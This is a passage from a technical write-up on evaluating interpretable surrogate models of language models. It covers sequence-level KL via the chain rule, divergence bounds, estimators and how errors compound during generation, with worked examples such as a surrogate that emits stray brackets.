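Putting this into the definition and changing the order of the sums gives one term for each position. The term for position t depends only on the tokens up to t. The probabilities of all the ways the text could go on after that add up to one, so the later tokens drop out, a step that *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) spells out in its proof. What remains is an average over the prefix y_<t and, for each prefix, an average over the next token. The inner average is the per-token KL at that position, so

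KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_{y_<t ~ P} [ KL( P(·|y_<t) ‖ Q(·|y_<t) ) ]

where E stands for the average over prefixes sampled from the original. This is the *chain rule* for KL. It's an identity and doesn't assume that errors are small, or that an error at one position is independent of an error at another. Exchanging P and Q gives the reverse sequence-level KL, with prefixes sampled from the surrogate.

The divergence is finite only if Q gives some probability to everything P can produce, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes. The softmax function gives every token some probability, but many systems discard unlikely tokens before they sample, and a token that only the surrogate discards makes the forward KL infinite. Under greedy decoding, each model puts all its probability on one token, so the KL at a position is either zero or infinite. A researcher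 who samples at temperature 0.7 also has to compute the KL between the distributions at 0.7. Otherwise, the prefixes will come from a different model than the one in the formula.

Continuations vary in length. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) handles this by treating the end-of-text token as a state that neither model can leave. Both models then make identical predictions at every later position, so those positions add nothing to the sum.

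The chain rule gives the sequence-level KL as a sum over tokens, whereas most papers report a per-token average. If every rollout has the same length T, the two differ only by a factor of T. If lengths vary, the relationship depends on how the average is taken. Suppose one rollout has 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.05 nats each. Their totals are 1 and 50 nats, so the estimate of the sequence-level KL is 25.5 nats. Averaging within each rollout first gives 0.03 nats per token, and multiplying by the mean length of 550 gives only 16.5 nats, because both rollouts get equal weight despite their different lengths. Dividing the total nats by the total tokens and then multiplying by the mean length gives the correct 25.5.

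### Which text gives which direction

Piskorz and colleagues prove the identity in both directions for *distillation*, in which a small student model is trained to imitate a larger teacher. They only tested distilled models, but the algebra applies to any two models with the same vocabulary, and a surrogate always shares its original's vocabulary.

| Text scored | Sum of forward per-token KL | Sum of reverse per-token KL |
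|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from the original | Forward sequence-level KL | Neither |
| Rollouts from the surrogate | Neither | Reverse sequence-level KL |
| A web corpus | Neither | Neither |

A researcher can easily end up in one of the "neither" cells by letting the surrogate generate text, then scoring it with the same forward KL used on the corpus. This is a valid measure of next-token agreement in the surrogate's contexts, but its sum isn't the divergence between the two models' outputs in either direction.

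Most scores that interpretability papers report are in the bottom row. Hu and colleagues are a partial exception. They tested on text from the original model, which is right for the forward direction, but their score, the share of positions where the top tokens differ, can't be converted into a KL.

### A stray token

Take a surrogate that matches its original except for one token, say a stray closing bracket. In ordinary contexts the surrogate emits the bracket with probability 0.001 and the original with probability one in a million. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. The forward KL at one position is

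10⁻⁶ ln(10⁻⁶ / 0.001) + 0.999999 ln(0.999999 / 0.999) ≈ 0.00099 nats

or 0.99 nats over 1,000 tokens. This would be an excellent score. Poduval and colleagues' residualized SAEs in Gemma-2-9B raised the loss by at least 26 times as much, even with clean activations. But the probability that the surrogate gets through 1,000 tokens without a bracket is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 63% of its rollouts contain a slip.

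How much a slip matters depends on what the surrogate does next. One version recovers at once, because its predictions after a stray bracket are the same as anywhere else. It writes 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 wrong token per rollout on average. Another version gets stuck. After a stray bracket, it writes another with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶, where the original would go back to normal text. Its token at position t is wrong if the first slip came at or before t, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding this up over 1,000 positions gives 368 wrong tokens per rollout on average.

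The forward KL hardly distinguishes the two. Right after a bracket, the stuck version's forward KL is ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, but the original writes only one bracket in a million tokens. In 1,000 tokens it writes 0.001 brackets on average, so the expected contribution is about 0.001 × 13.8 = 0.014 nats.

The reverse KL averages over the surrogate's own text. In an ordinary context it is

0.001 ln(0.001 / 10⁻⁶) + 0.999 ln(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats

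which comes to 5.9 nats over 1,000 tokens for the version that recovers. The stuck version spends about 368 positions per rollout in a context that ends in a stray bracket, at 13.8 nats each.

| Over 1,000 tokens | Recovers at once | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a slip | 63% | 63% |
| Wrong tokens, on average | 1 | 368 |
| Forward KL | 0.99 nats | 1.01 nats |
| Reverse KL | 5.9 nats | about 5,080 nats |

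A test would usually miss even the small difference in forward KL. A hundred rollouts from the original, 100,000 tokens in all, have less than a 10% chance of containing a stray bracket, and the two versions score exactly the same on text without one. If the stuck version repeated the bracket with probability one, its forward KL would be infinite, but the typical test would still return 0.99.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no bound on the sequence-level KL can limit the worst per-token KL. They consider two models that agree except in one context, where the KL is 1 nat and which the sampling model reaches with probability p. The sequence-level KL is then p, which can be arbitrarily small while the KL in that context stays at 1 nat. They were studying reinforcement learning, where a model's probabilities differ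 slightly between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it, but the proof holds for any pair of models.

The reverse KL can also miss behaviour that the surrogate has lost. Suppose that, on some set of prompts, the original opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the surrogate does so only once in a million. If the two agree otherwise, the reverse KL at that first token is about 0.11 nats and the forward KL about 1.06. The surrogate's rollouts contain practically no refusals, so a test on them can't reveal much about the lost behaviour and would miss most of what happens inside a refusal. The reverse direction matters most for judging whether a surrogate can stand in for the original in generation, since that is where runaway errors appear, but the forward direction is the better check for lost behaviour.

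### What a sequence-level KL guarantees

A figure in nats is hard to interpret by itself. Total variation is easier. Between two distributions over whole continuations, it's the largest difference in the probability of anything that can be read off the text, such as a correct final answer or the presence of a name. The bound that holds for single tokens, known as Pinsker's inequality, holds here too:

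TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For a sequence-level KL of 1 nat the bound is 0.71. The true total variation in the stray-token example is 0.63 for both versions, so the bound is not far off. (Total variation counts a rollout with one stray bracket and a rollout full of them alike.)

As Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out, Pinsker's inequality says nothing once the KL passes 2 nats, because the bound exceeds 1 and total variation never does. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound instead:

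TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

This bound stays below 1 for any finite KL and is at most √2 times Pinsker's. Pinsker's is tighter up to a KL of about 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

| Sequence-level KL | Per token, over 1,000 tokens | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 0.00002 nats | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 nats | 0.0005 nats | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 nat | 0.001 nats | 0.71 | 0.80 |
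| 2 nats | 0.002 nats | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 nats | 0.005 nats | none | 0.997 |
| 10 nats | 0.01 nats | none | 0.99998 |

A guarantee that no behaviour changes in frequency by more than ten percentage points over 1,000 tokens therefore requires a per-token KL of about 0.00002 nats. Present surrogates are far from this. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposed model had a loss 0.13 nats above the original's when its unimportant pieces were scaled down at random. If its KL on the original's own text were similar, Pinsker's bound would reach 1 within 16 tokens and no longer limit the change in frequency. The other bound would be very close to 1 soon afterwards.

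These are upper bounds, and a surrogate may do much better. Total variation is the same in both directions, so a researcher can compute the bound from either KL and use the smaller one. For the stuck surrogate, the reverse KL of 5,080 nats gives no useful bound, but the forward KL of 1.01 nats still limits the total variation to 0.71. Comparing only part of the output also can't increase the divergence. If only the number at the end of a solution matters, the KL between the two models' distributions over that number is at most the sequence-level KL. It may be far smaller, because rewordings that leave the number unchanged no longer count.

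A tighter bound holds for behaviour that the original never shows. If the surrogate shows such a behaviour A with probability Q(A), the forward KL is at least −ln(1 − Q(A)), so Q(A) is at most 1 − e^(−KL). At a forward KL of 1 nat, Q(A) can be up to 63%, almost exactly the share of rollouts with a slip in the example.

The same inequalities limit how much the two models' contexts can differ. Li and colleagues compare two ways to calculate this limit when the per-token KL is at most 0.0001 nats in every context. The first converts the KL at each position to total variation and then adds the results. This gives at most 0.0071 per token, so the limit reaches 1, where it's useless, after about 140 tokens. The second adds up the KL and then converts the total, so the limit grows with the square root of the length and is only 0.45 after 4,096 tokens. But this calculation needs the worst per-token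 KL over all contexts, which a test on sampled text can't establish.

### Estimating the sum

The simplest estimator of the forward KL, which follows from its definition, is the mean of ln [P(y) / Q(y)] over M continuations sampled from the original. This *Monte Carlo* estimate is correct on average, but it varies a lot from sample to sample and can be negative, although the true KL never is.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, analyse a better estimator than the plain average of sampled log-ratios. At each position of a sampled continuation, it replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with the full KL between the two next-token distributions. This is an example of *Rao–Blackwellization*, which means computing part of an average exactly instead of sampling it. They prove that the estimate is still correct on average and that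 its variance is never larger than the plain estimator's. It also can't be negative, since each term is a KL. It takes little extra computation, because both models already produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The better estimator is convenient for interpretability researchers because it uses the per-token KL that many of them already compute. It sums this KL over each continuation, using text that the right model wrote.

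Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, comparing it with the same model before fine-tuning. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. Both estimators gave a KL of 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for plain Monte Carlo and 0.11 for the Rao–Blackwellized version. With ten, these fell to 0.05 and 0.03. The plain estimator therefore needs roughly twice as many continuations for the same precision.

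A popular alternative by Schulman adds Q(y) / P(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero and keeps every estimate from being negative. In the experiment, however, this estimator returned 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, because a continuation is occasionally far more probable under Q than under P, which makes the ratio enormous. Reducing the weight on the added term to its best value fixed this but gave no advantage over plain Monte Carlo.

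Rao–Blackwellization removes the randomness in drawing each next token, but not the randomness in which contexts the rollout reaches. In the stray-token example, 37% of rollouts from the version of the surrogate that recovers contain no bracket, and for each of these the plain estimate of the reverse KL is about −1 nat. It is 5.9 nats with one bracket and 12.8 with two. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 5.9 nats for every rollout. For the stuck version, the Rao–Blackwellized estimate still depends on when the first slip comes. It ranges from 5.9 nats for a rollout that never slips to almost 14,000 for one that slips at the start, with a standard deviation of about 5,000. A hundred rollouts give the mean to within about 10%.

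In principle, a researcher could estimate the reverse KL from the original's rollouts by weighting each one by Q(y) / P(y). Amini and colleagues give this formula for reinforcement learning, where the samples often come from a slightly older version of the same model. The method works if the two models are close. It would fail for the stuck surrogate, because the rollouts that dominate the average are long runs of brackets, which the original almost never writes.

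### Corpus text

Corpus text takes the least compute to score because it already exists and a transformer can process all positions of a known text in one pass. The same text can also be used for every surrogate, which makes comparisons easy.

The disadvantage is that the score depends on the corpus's own mixture of contexts. Suppose a badly scraped corpus had a stray bracket in every hundred tokens. A sample of 1,000 tokens would then contain about ten contexts that end in a bracket, and the stuck surrogate would score about 139 nats. On a clean corpus it would score 0.99 nats. Neither score is close to the surrogate's reverse KL, and 139 nats isn't close to its forward KL either.

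The choice of corpus also matters for actual surrogates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for several models on two web collections, the Pile and FineWeb, and on text each model had generated. They measured the rise in loss on five kinds of text, including simple children's stories, and found that it varied with the evaluation text. SAEs trained on the model's own text gave results that were more stable across the five than those of SAEs trained on FineWeb, and about as stable as those of SAEs trained on the Pile. A low score on one corpus may therefore reflect how much that corpus resembles the training text. Cho and colleagues measured loss, so their results don't show how the divergence from the original model changed.

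*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives a way to estimate sequence-level KL from corpus text. It compares 1,018 models on 10,000 short texts from the Pile. For a pair of models, the variance of the difference in log-probability across texts is approximately twice the KL between them, provided both are close to the distribution the corpus came from. The average difference only indicates which model fits the corpus better. A surrogate with rare but severe faults breaks the closeness condition. In the stray-token example, if the original had written the corpus, the difference in log-probability would be the same for 999 texts in 1,000, and the method would estimate the forward KL at about 0.02 nats, a fortieth of the true value.

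### The original's own samples

The original's rollouts take longer to produce because their tokens must be generated one at a time. But a researcher only has to generate them once, and can then score any number of surrogates on them with a single pass for each. The scores estimate the forward sequence-level KL with only sampling error, and they show whether a surrogate has lost some behavior of the original.

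The prompts used to generate the text matter. Cho and colleagues generated theirs from just the marker that begins a document. In about 121 million tokens of text from Gemma 2B, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as a first token, and the distribution of first tokens diverged from the model's own by 2.24 nats. For Llama 3.1 8B the divergence was 0.11 nats. Low coverage is partly harmless, because most tokens are very unlikely openings. Still, a surrogate that people will use on mathematics problems should be tested on continuations of mathematics problems, and text generated without a prompt may contain few of them.

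What these samples miss is everything the surrogate does after its own mistakes.

### The surrogate's own samples

Rollouts from the surrogate give the reverse sequence-level KL, and they are the only text that reliably contains the contexts where a runaway error would occur. But they are the least reusable, because each new surrogate or new setting of the same surrogate needs its own rollouts, which the original model then has to score. Some surrogates are also very slow to run, especially those with a layer rewritten in natural language.

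Developers of compressed models have run into the same computational demands. *FAIR-Calib* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, in diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over many rounds. Its theory starts from the chain rule, over the partly filled answers that the original model reaches. But the researchers judged that repeatedly rolling out the quantized model while adjusting it would take too much computation, so they matched internal activations on ordinary text instead. This objection is weaker for someone who only wants to evaluate a surrogate, because evaluation needs one set of rollouts, while adjustment needs new ones after every change.

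A per-token score on the surrogate's text can also look good when that text is incoherent. Piskorz and colleagues used the forward KL to train a small Llama model to match a larger one on text the small model had generated. Early in training, this text became largely incoherent, but the forward KL was low at many positions because both models spread their probability across almost the whole vocabulary. In general, the original model's predictions are a weaker guide when the prefix is unfamiliar. An interpretable surrogate that generates incoherent text could score well for the same reason.

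Summing over the whole rollout helps because it includes the positions where the text first went wrong. Reporting the original's entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, reveals the problem. In these experiments the entropy approached 12 nats, about as high as the vocabulary allows. It would be far lower on coherent text.

### Mixtures of the two

Text can also come from both models. The simplest scheme lets the original write the first part of a continuation and the surrogate the rest, which limits how far the surrogate can stray before scoring begins. Piskorz and colleagues instead blend the two at every token, using a weighted average of their log-probabilities. A single number sets the balance, from the original alone at −1 to the surrogate alone at 1. A researcher could vary this number to see when a surrogate's scores start to deteriorate. The sum of per-token KL on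 blended text is not a sequence-level KL between the two models in either direction, so these results are useful for diagnosis but don't replace the other two tests.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses a mixture of a model before and after reinforcement learning, in which one version writes and the other takes over at any position where the KL between them exceeds a threshold ε. By the chain rule, the resulting text diverges from what the second version alone would write by at most ε per token. If a surrogate writes and the original takes over whenever the reverse KL exceeds 0.001 nats, the sequence-level KL over 1,000 tokens can't exceed 1 nat. That bound applies only to the mixed text, and the positions where the original took over don't count as evidence of the surrogate's fidelity. How often the original takes over is also informative. At that threshold, it would replace the stuck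 surrogate at every position, because the surrogate's reverse KL is 0.0059 nats even in ordinary contexts. With the threshold at 0.01, the original would take over only after a stray bracket, and a single token from it would end the loop.

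## Testing whether errors grow during generation

After a surrogate generates an odd token, it may continue normally, or the token may lead to more mistakes. Robotics researchers first met this problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of what the expert did in each situation. A program that steers slightly wrong reaches parts of the road missing from the recordings, where it steers worse and drifts further off. A surrogate also learns to copy, but it produces tokens instead of steering commands and responds to the text so far instead of the view of the road.

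### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much worse a copy can do than the expert it imitates. If the copy makes a mistake with average probability e per step in the situations the expert encounters, its total cost over T steps is at most e·T² more than the expert's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with its assumptions, which are that each step has a cost of at most 1 and that e is at least the probability that the copy and the expert act differently. The limit holds whether or not the copy can recover from its mistakes.

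The chance that the copy makes a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most e·T. After that mistake it may fail at every remaining step, of which there are at most T, so the expected number of mistakes is at most e·T². If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be only about e·T. For e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, that is about 1 mistake without after-effects and up to 1,000 with them.

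Some processes come within a small factor of the upper figure. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work on sequence prediction, in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)] / (4e) + 1/2.

The formula fits, for instance, a model that must keep repeating one of two symbols by copying its own last output. A copying error makes every later symbol wrong until a second error restores the correct one. With e = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives 284 wrong symbols.

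Language models draw tokens at random, so two models' outputs can differ without either being wrong. The bound still applies if e is the average total variation distance between their next-token distributions on the original's text, because this distance is the lowest probability of disagreement that coordinating their draws can achieve. KL divergence can't replace total variation because it can be smaller and has no upper limit. For the surrogate that gets stuck on stray brackets, KL divergence reaches about 5,000 nats over 1,000 tokens, whereas the e·T² bound would be about 1,000.

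Whether a copy's extra cost is closer to e·T or e·T² depends on whether its mistakes can be repaired. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and prove that the extra cost is at most u·e·T. A slightly odd word in an essay may cause no further errors, but a wrong digit early in a calculation can spoil every later line. In this bound, however, e is the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches, which a test on fixed text can't measure.

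### When next-token training avoids the quadratic cost

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic growth came partly from the loss that earlier work had analysed. They study training with cross-entropy loss, which language models also use, and first consider an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. For such an expert, the number of recorded runs the copy needs doesn't depend on T if three conditions hold: the family of models that training searches contains one that matches the expert exactly; the models share parameters across steps, as a transformer does; and the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range. If every step can earn up to 1, the number of runs grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

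Their proof is based on whole runs, where a run fails if the copy and the expert disagree anywhere in it. Until the first disagreement, both have been in exactly the same situations, so the probability of a failed run is the same whichever of them is in control. The older argument added up mistakes in the expert's situations and then multiplied by T to cover the copy's situations. Comparing whole runs makes that factor unnecessary.

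Experts that act at random, such as a language model that samples its tokens, are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues prove that, with rewards at every step, the number of runs must grow as T² in the worst case, even if the copy can query the expert during training. The number grows linearly again under a condition much like Ross and colleagues' small u. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. In their simplified experiments on text, the shortfall was also largely independent of length, though they call those results "more nuanced".

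### Surrogates that cannot match the original

Most interpretable surrogates fail the first condition. For example, a transcoder with 50 active features can almost never reproduce an MLP exactly, however long it is trained. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which statisticians call *misspecification*. It compares two models using the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions P and Q over whole texts, Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))². The unsquared distance limits how far the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can fall when one model replaces the other.

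They prove that for some families of models, the best member has a squared distance of at most ε², but next-token training picks a member whose squared distance is of order ε²T, growing with the length T until it reaches a constant. If ε² = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the best surrogate in the family would lose at most one percentage point of quality. The one that training picks would have a squared distance of order 0.1, which allows a loss of about 30 points.

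Better training can only partly fix this. In the worst case, the ratio between the two squared distances is infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce it to roughly T by smoothing the loss, which requires the expert's own probabilities, which a researcher building a surrogate has. They also prove that no training objective that sums a loss over tokens can do better than order T. This result applies to transcoders trained on the KL at each position. A method that compares distributions over whole sequences avoids the growth, but its optimisation requires too much computation to be practical.

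These results describe the worst possible family of models, and an actual family of surrogates may behave much better. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, the growth disappears if some member of the family is close to the original in chi-squared divergence, Σ Q(y)²/P(y) − 1, which becomes very large when the surrogate gives appreciable probability to a text that the original would almost never write. The stray bracket contributes about 1 at a single position, although it barely changes the forward KL. So before generating anything, a researcher can look for tokens to which the surrogate gives a modest probability and the original almost none.

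Neither theory covers SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations, because their training loss isn't a loss on tokens. Finding out whether their errors grow requires measurement.

### Measuring excess accumulated error

Researchers in language generation call the mismatch between training on given text and generating from one's own *exposure bias*. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, turned the imitation-learning bounds into a way to measure its effect. Let e(l) be the average per-token error over the first l positions of the original's text, and R(l) the total error over the first l positions of the surrogate's rollouts. The excess accumulated error is

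[R(l) − l·e(l)] / [l·e(l)].

At an average error of 0.02 per step, the expected total over 500 steps is 10. A total of 14 on the surrogate's rollouts would exceed that by 40%.

A researcher samples continuations of the same prompts from both models, with the same temperature and maximum length, and then runs both models over both sets of text. At each position, the researcher records the divergence between the two next-token distributions, always using the same measure and direction. Arora and colleagues use forward KL. Summing forward KL over the surrogate's text doesn't give a sequence-level KL in either direction, but the test only needs to compare the same quantity in two sets of contexts. A researcher who wants to apply the e·T² bound should also record total variation.

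At the first generated position, both models condition only on the prompt, so the two divergences must be identical and a difference points to a bug in the code. At later positions, some continuations have already ended. If the surrogate tends to stop early, its late positions come only from prompts that lead to long answers. Comparing the two models at each position only on prompts where neither continuation has ended ensures that both are measured on the same prompts. Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, because the tokens of one rollout share a history and are far from independent.

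A single figure at the end can't distinguish growing errors from a one-off shift. Suppose the total in the example had reached 7 after 250 steps, where the prediction was 5. The excess would already have been 40%, the same as at the end, so the surrogate's text would have been somewhat harder from early on, with no sign of further deterioration. If the total after 250 steps had instead been 6, the errors would be compounding, because the excess would have risen from 20% to 40% overall and would be 60% in the second half alone.

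Arora and colleagues treat l·e(l) as a lower bound on R(l), which assumes that errors never shrink on the surrogate's own text. But the excess can be negative. A surrogate may write blander text than the original, on which the two models agree more easily. It may also start repeating itself, as some models stored at very low precision do, and both models then predict the next repeat with near certainty. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem when distilling large models into small ones. The small models sometimes repeated phrases, and the large models gave those phrases high scores. Reports of a low or negative excess should therefore include a count of repeated phrases.

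### Errors that come from length alone

Some surrogates get worse at later positions even on fixed text. One set of SAEs for GPT-2 small was trained only on 128-token stretches of web text. In 2024 tests on web text of up to 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the rise in loss were normal up to about position 128, then climbed steeply. The climb was especially steep in the early layers, while one late layer stayed normal until about position 200. The size of the activations hardly changed across positions. At the first layer, the likely cause is the signal that marks each token's position, since the SAE's training data included no late positions. The cause in later layers is less clear.

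A researcher who looked only at rollouts from a model with such an SAE spliced in would see error rise with length and might well blame the surrogate's earlier mistakes. Comparing the error with that on the original's text at the same positions prevents this. Suppose the error on the original's text is 0.02 per token up to position 128 and 0.06 after it. Over 500 tokens, the total is 128 × 0.02 + 372 × 0.06 ≈ 24.9. If the error on the surrogate's rollouts also totals 24.9, the excess is zero. A researcher who multiplied the 0.02 measured on short texts by 500 would predict 10 and report an excess of 149%.

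Matching doesn't fully remove the problem, because an SAE that fails beyond its trained length will also produce more bad tokens there, and those can cause compounding that wouldn't have occurred in shorter texts. The simplest remedy is to run the test twice, once with the prompt and continuation together within the trained length, and once at the length expected in actual use.

### The first measurements

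Arora and colleagues applied their measure to the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. As an approximate "original", they used the same model after further training on Wikipedia articles. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages, let it continue for up to 512 tokens, and compared different ways of picking the next token.

| How GPT-2 picked tokens | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
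|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, keeping five candidate texts | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |

Human text scored 0.03 for repetition. The per-token error on fixed text doesn't depend on how GPT-2 picks tokens, so the spread from 25% to 70% comes entirely from the contexts each method produces. Measuring a surrogate's excess with sampling therefore gives little information about its excess under greedy decoding.

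Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic because the excess rose almost in proportion to length. But the excess was modest. The largest figure in the table is 70%, whereas the excess at 512 tokens would have been 51,100% if the total had reached the limit of e·T². Over the lengths they tested, most of the error was still what one would predict from fixed text.

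They also found that the loss on held-out text correlated at 0.9997 with the average per-token error, but only at 0.40 with the total error in generation divided by length. The first correlation is high almost by definition. The second fits their argument that loss doesn't measure how errors accumulate. But both correlations were computed across different lengths for a single model, so they don't establish whether the loss would rank two surrogates in the wrong order.

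Measuring error growth is cleaner for a surrogate in one respect, because the original model can be run directly instead of approximated. GPT-2 and its Wikipedia-trained copy differ in both knowledge and writing style, so some of the growth in error may come from GPT-2 drifting away from an encyclopedic style.

Gu and colleagues later used exposure bias to compare ways of training distilled models. They trained small models to reduce reverse KL on text generated mostly by those models, and reported less exposure bias than in small models trained on fixed text. This supports the idea that contexts from a model's own rollouts matter, but the networks were trained as a whole. An SAE in one layer is far less able to correct its own drift.

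### Evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length by changing the record of the model's earlier turns. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running sum. The models had all the knowledge they needed, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

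This decline would be expected even if accuracy per turn were constant, because a model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of making an error within 69 turns. But accuracy on individual turns also fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong ones. With a perfectly correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, which they attributed to length. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled length much better, but even those with hundreds of billions of parameters still showed self-conditioning.

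Because the experiment changed only the history, it is good evidence that a model's past mistakes cause later ones. But it measured whether sums were correct, whereas a fidelity test measures agreement with the original model. The original self-conditions too, so given a page of wrong sums, it and a good surrogate may both keep making mistakes, with almost the same next-token distributions. The surrogate's answers would get steadily worse while its per-token KL stayed flat. The two models would then differ in how often they make the first mistake. Self-conditioning would increase the excess accumulated error only if the surrogate picked up bad patterns from its context more readily than the original, or if its replaced parts worked worse on text containing mistakes.

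*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compares two models' distributions, though neither model is a surrogate. Chakrabarti had language models write long factual answers, checked each claim, and scored the text with a stronger model as the reference. An unsupported claim raised the risk that the next claim would also be unsupported. That risk was 1.08 times as high as after a supported claim for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 times as high for the 8-billion-parameter model.

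Part of that trend arises because the ratio has a maximum. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, so its ratio could not have gone above 1.35. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that rate was 29%. But the effect was also stronger in the larger model, since the ratios imply that the rate was about 21 percentage points higher after an unsupported claim, compared with about 6 for the smallest model. Chakrabarti kept only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to rule out differences in difficulty between topics, but two neighbouring claims could still both be unsupported because they concern the same obscure detail.

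Chakrabarti also intervened by reshaping the smaller model's distribution wherever the two models' disagreement crossed a threshold. This made the disagreement vary less from token to token but kept its average the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Reshaping only in the gap between an unsupported claim and the next one prevented 21% to 60% of the second mistakes. The gap therefore matters, but the reshaping draws on the stronger model's knowledge and might help after a true claim too.

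The most useful result for fidelity is that the reverse KL between the writing model and the stronger one spiked at the start of an unsupported claim, then took three to five tokens to fall by half. The models' token predictions quickly became similar again, but mistaken claims still clustered together.

### Evidence that growth is limited

Earlier language models already had some ability to recover from their own errors. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports tests of the quality, diversity and consistency of generated text, and a human evaluation. Having a model continue its own text did limited harm, and the harm did not increase as the model-generated prefix grew longer. It should have increased if errors were accumulating.

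This test and Arora and colleagues' measured different things, so their results only appear to conflict. A text can drift from what a reference model would predict and still be good. That drift matters for a surrogate that has to reproduce its original, even if readers wouldn't mind it. The older result is more relevant for a surrogate that only has to write coherent answers, although it comes from models much weaker than today's.

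Another reason to expect limited growth comes from the uneven importance of tokens. A popular argument has it that if each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which for e = 0.01 and n = 100 is already down to 37%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens follow easily from their neighbours. They suggest that only k *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical turns, carry a substantial risk:

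P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Unequal error rates across tokens do not by themselves slow the decay. If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 0.01%, the formula gives a 37% chance of no errors. Spreading the same expected number of errors evenly over all the tokens also gives 37%. The two calculations differ only when the text gets longer and the number of key tokens doesn't grow in proportion. At 2,000 tokens with still only 90 key tokens, the formula gives 33%, while applying the average rate from the 1,000-token text to every token gives 14%. With 180 key tokens, the formula also gives 14%.

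The result therefore depends on how k grows with n, which Arbuzov and colleagues do not measure. They rely on an estimate that a stable share of tokens in natural text, about 9%, depends on distant context. But a stable share would make k grow in proportion to n, and the exponential decay would return. They call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and note that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The distinction between kinds of token is still useful because a test can score each kind separately. It is of little help in studying whether errors compound, because in both formulas one mistake does not raise the risk of the next.

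Reasoning models are the strongest measured exception to self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3 models that write out working before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the task correctly, may make it less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the set-up deleted the working from earlier turns, and the new working didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't write out working, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

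It is uncertain how much of this protection would apply to a surrogate of a reasoning model. The experiment tested recovery between turns, but a surrogate that drifts halfway through 13,000 tokens of reasoning has no new turn in which to recover. All its earlier working, including the mistakes, stays in the context as it continues the answer.

### What decides between growth and recovery

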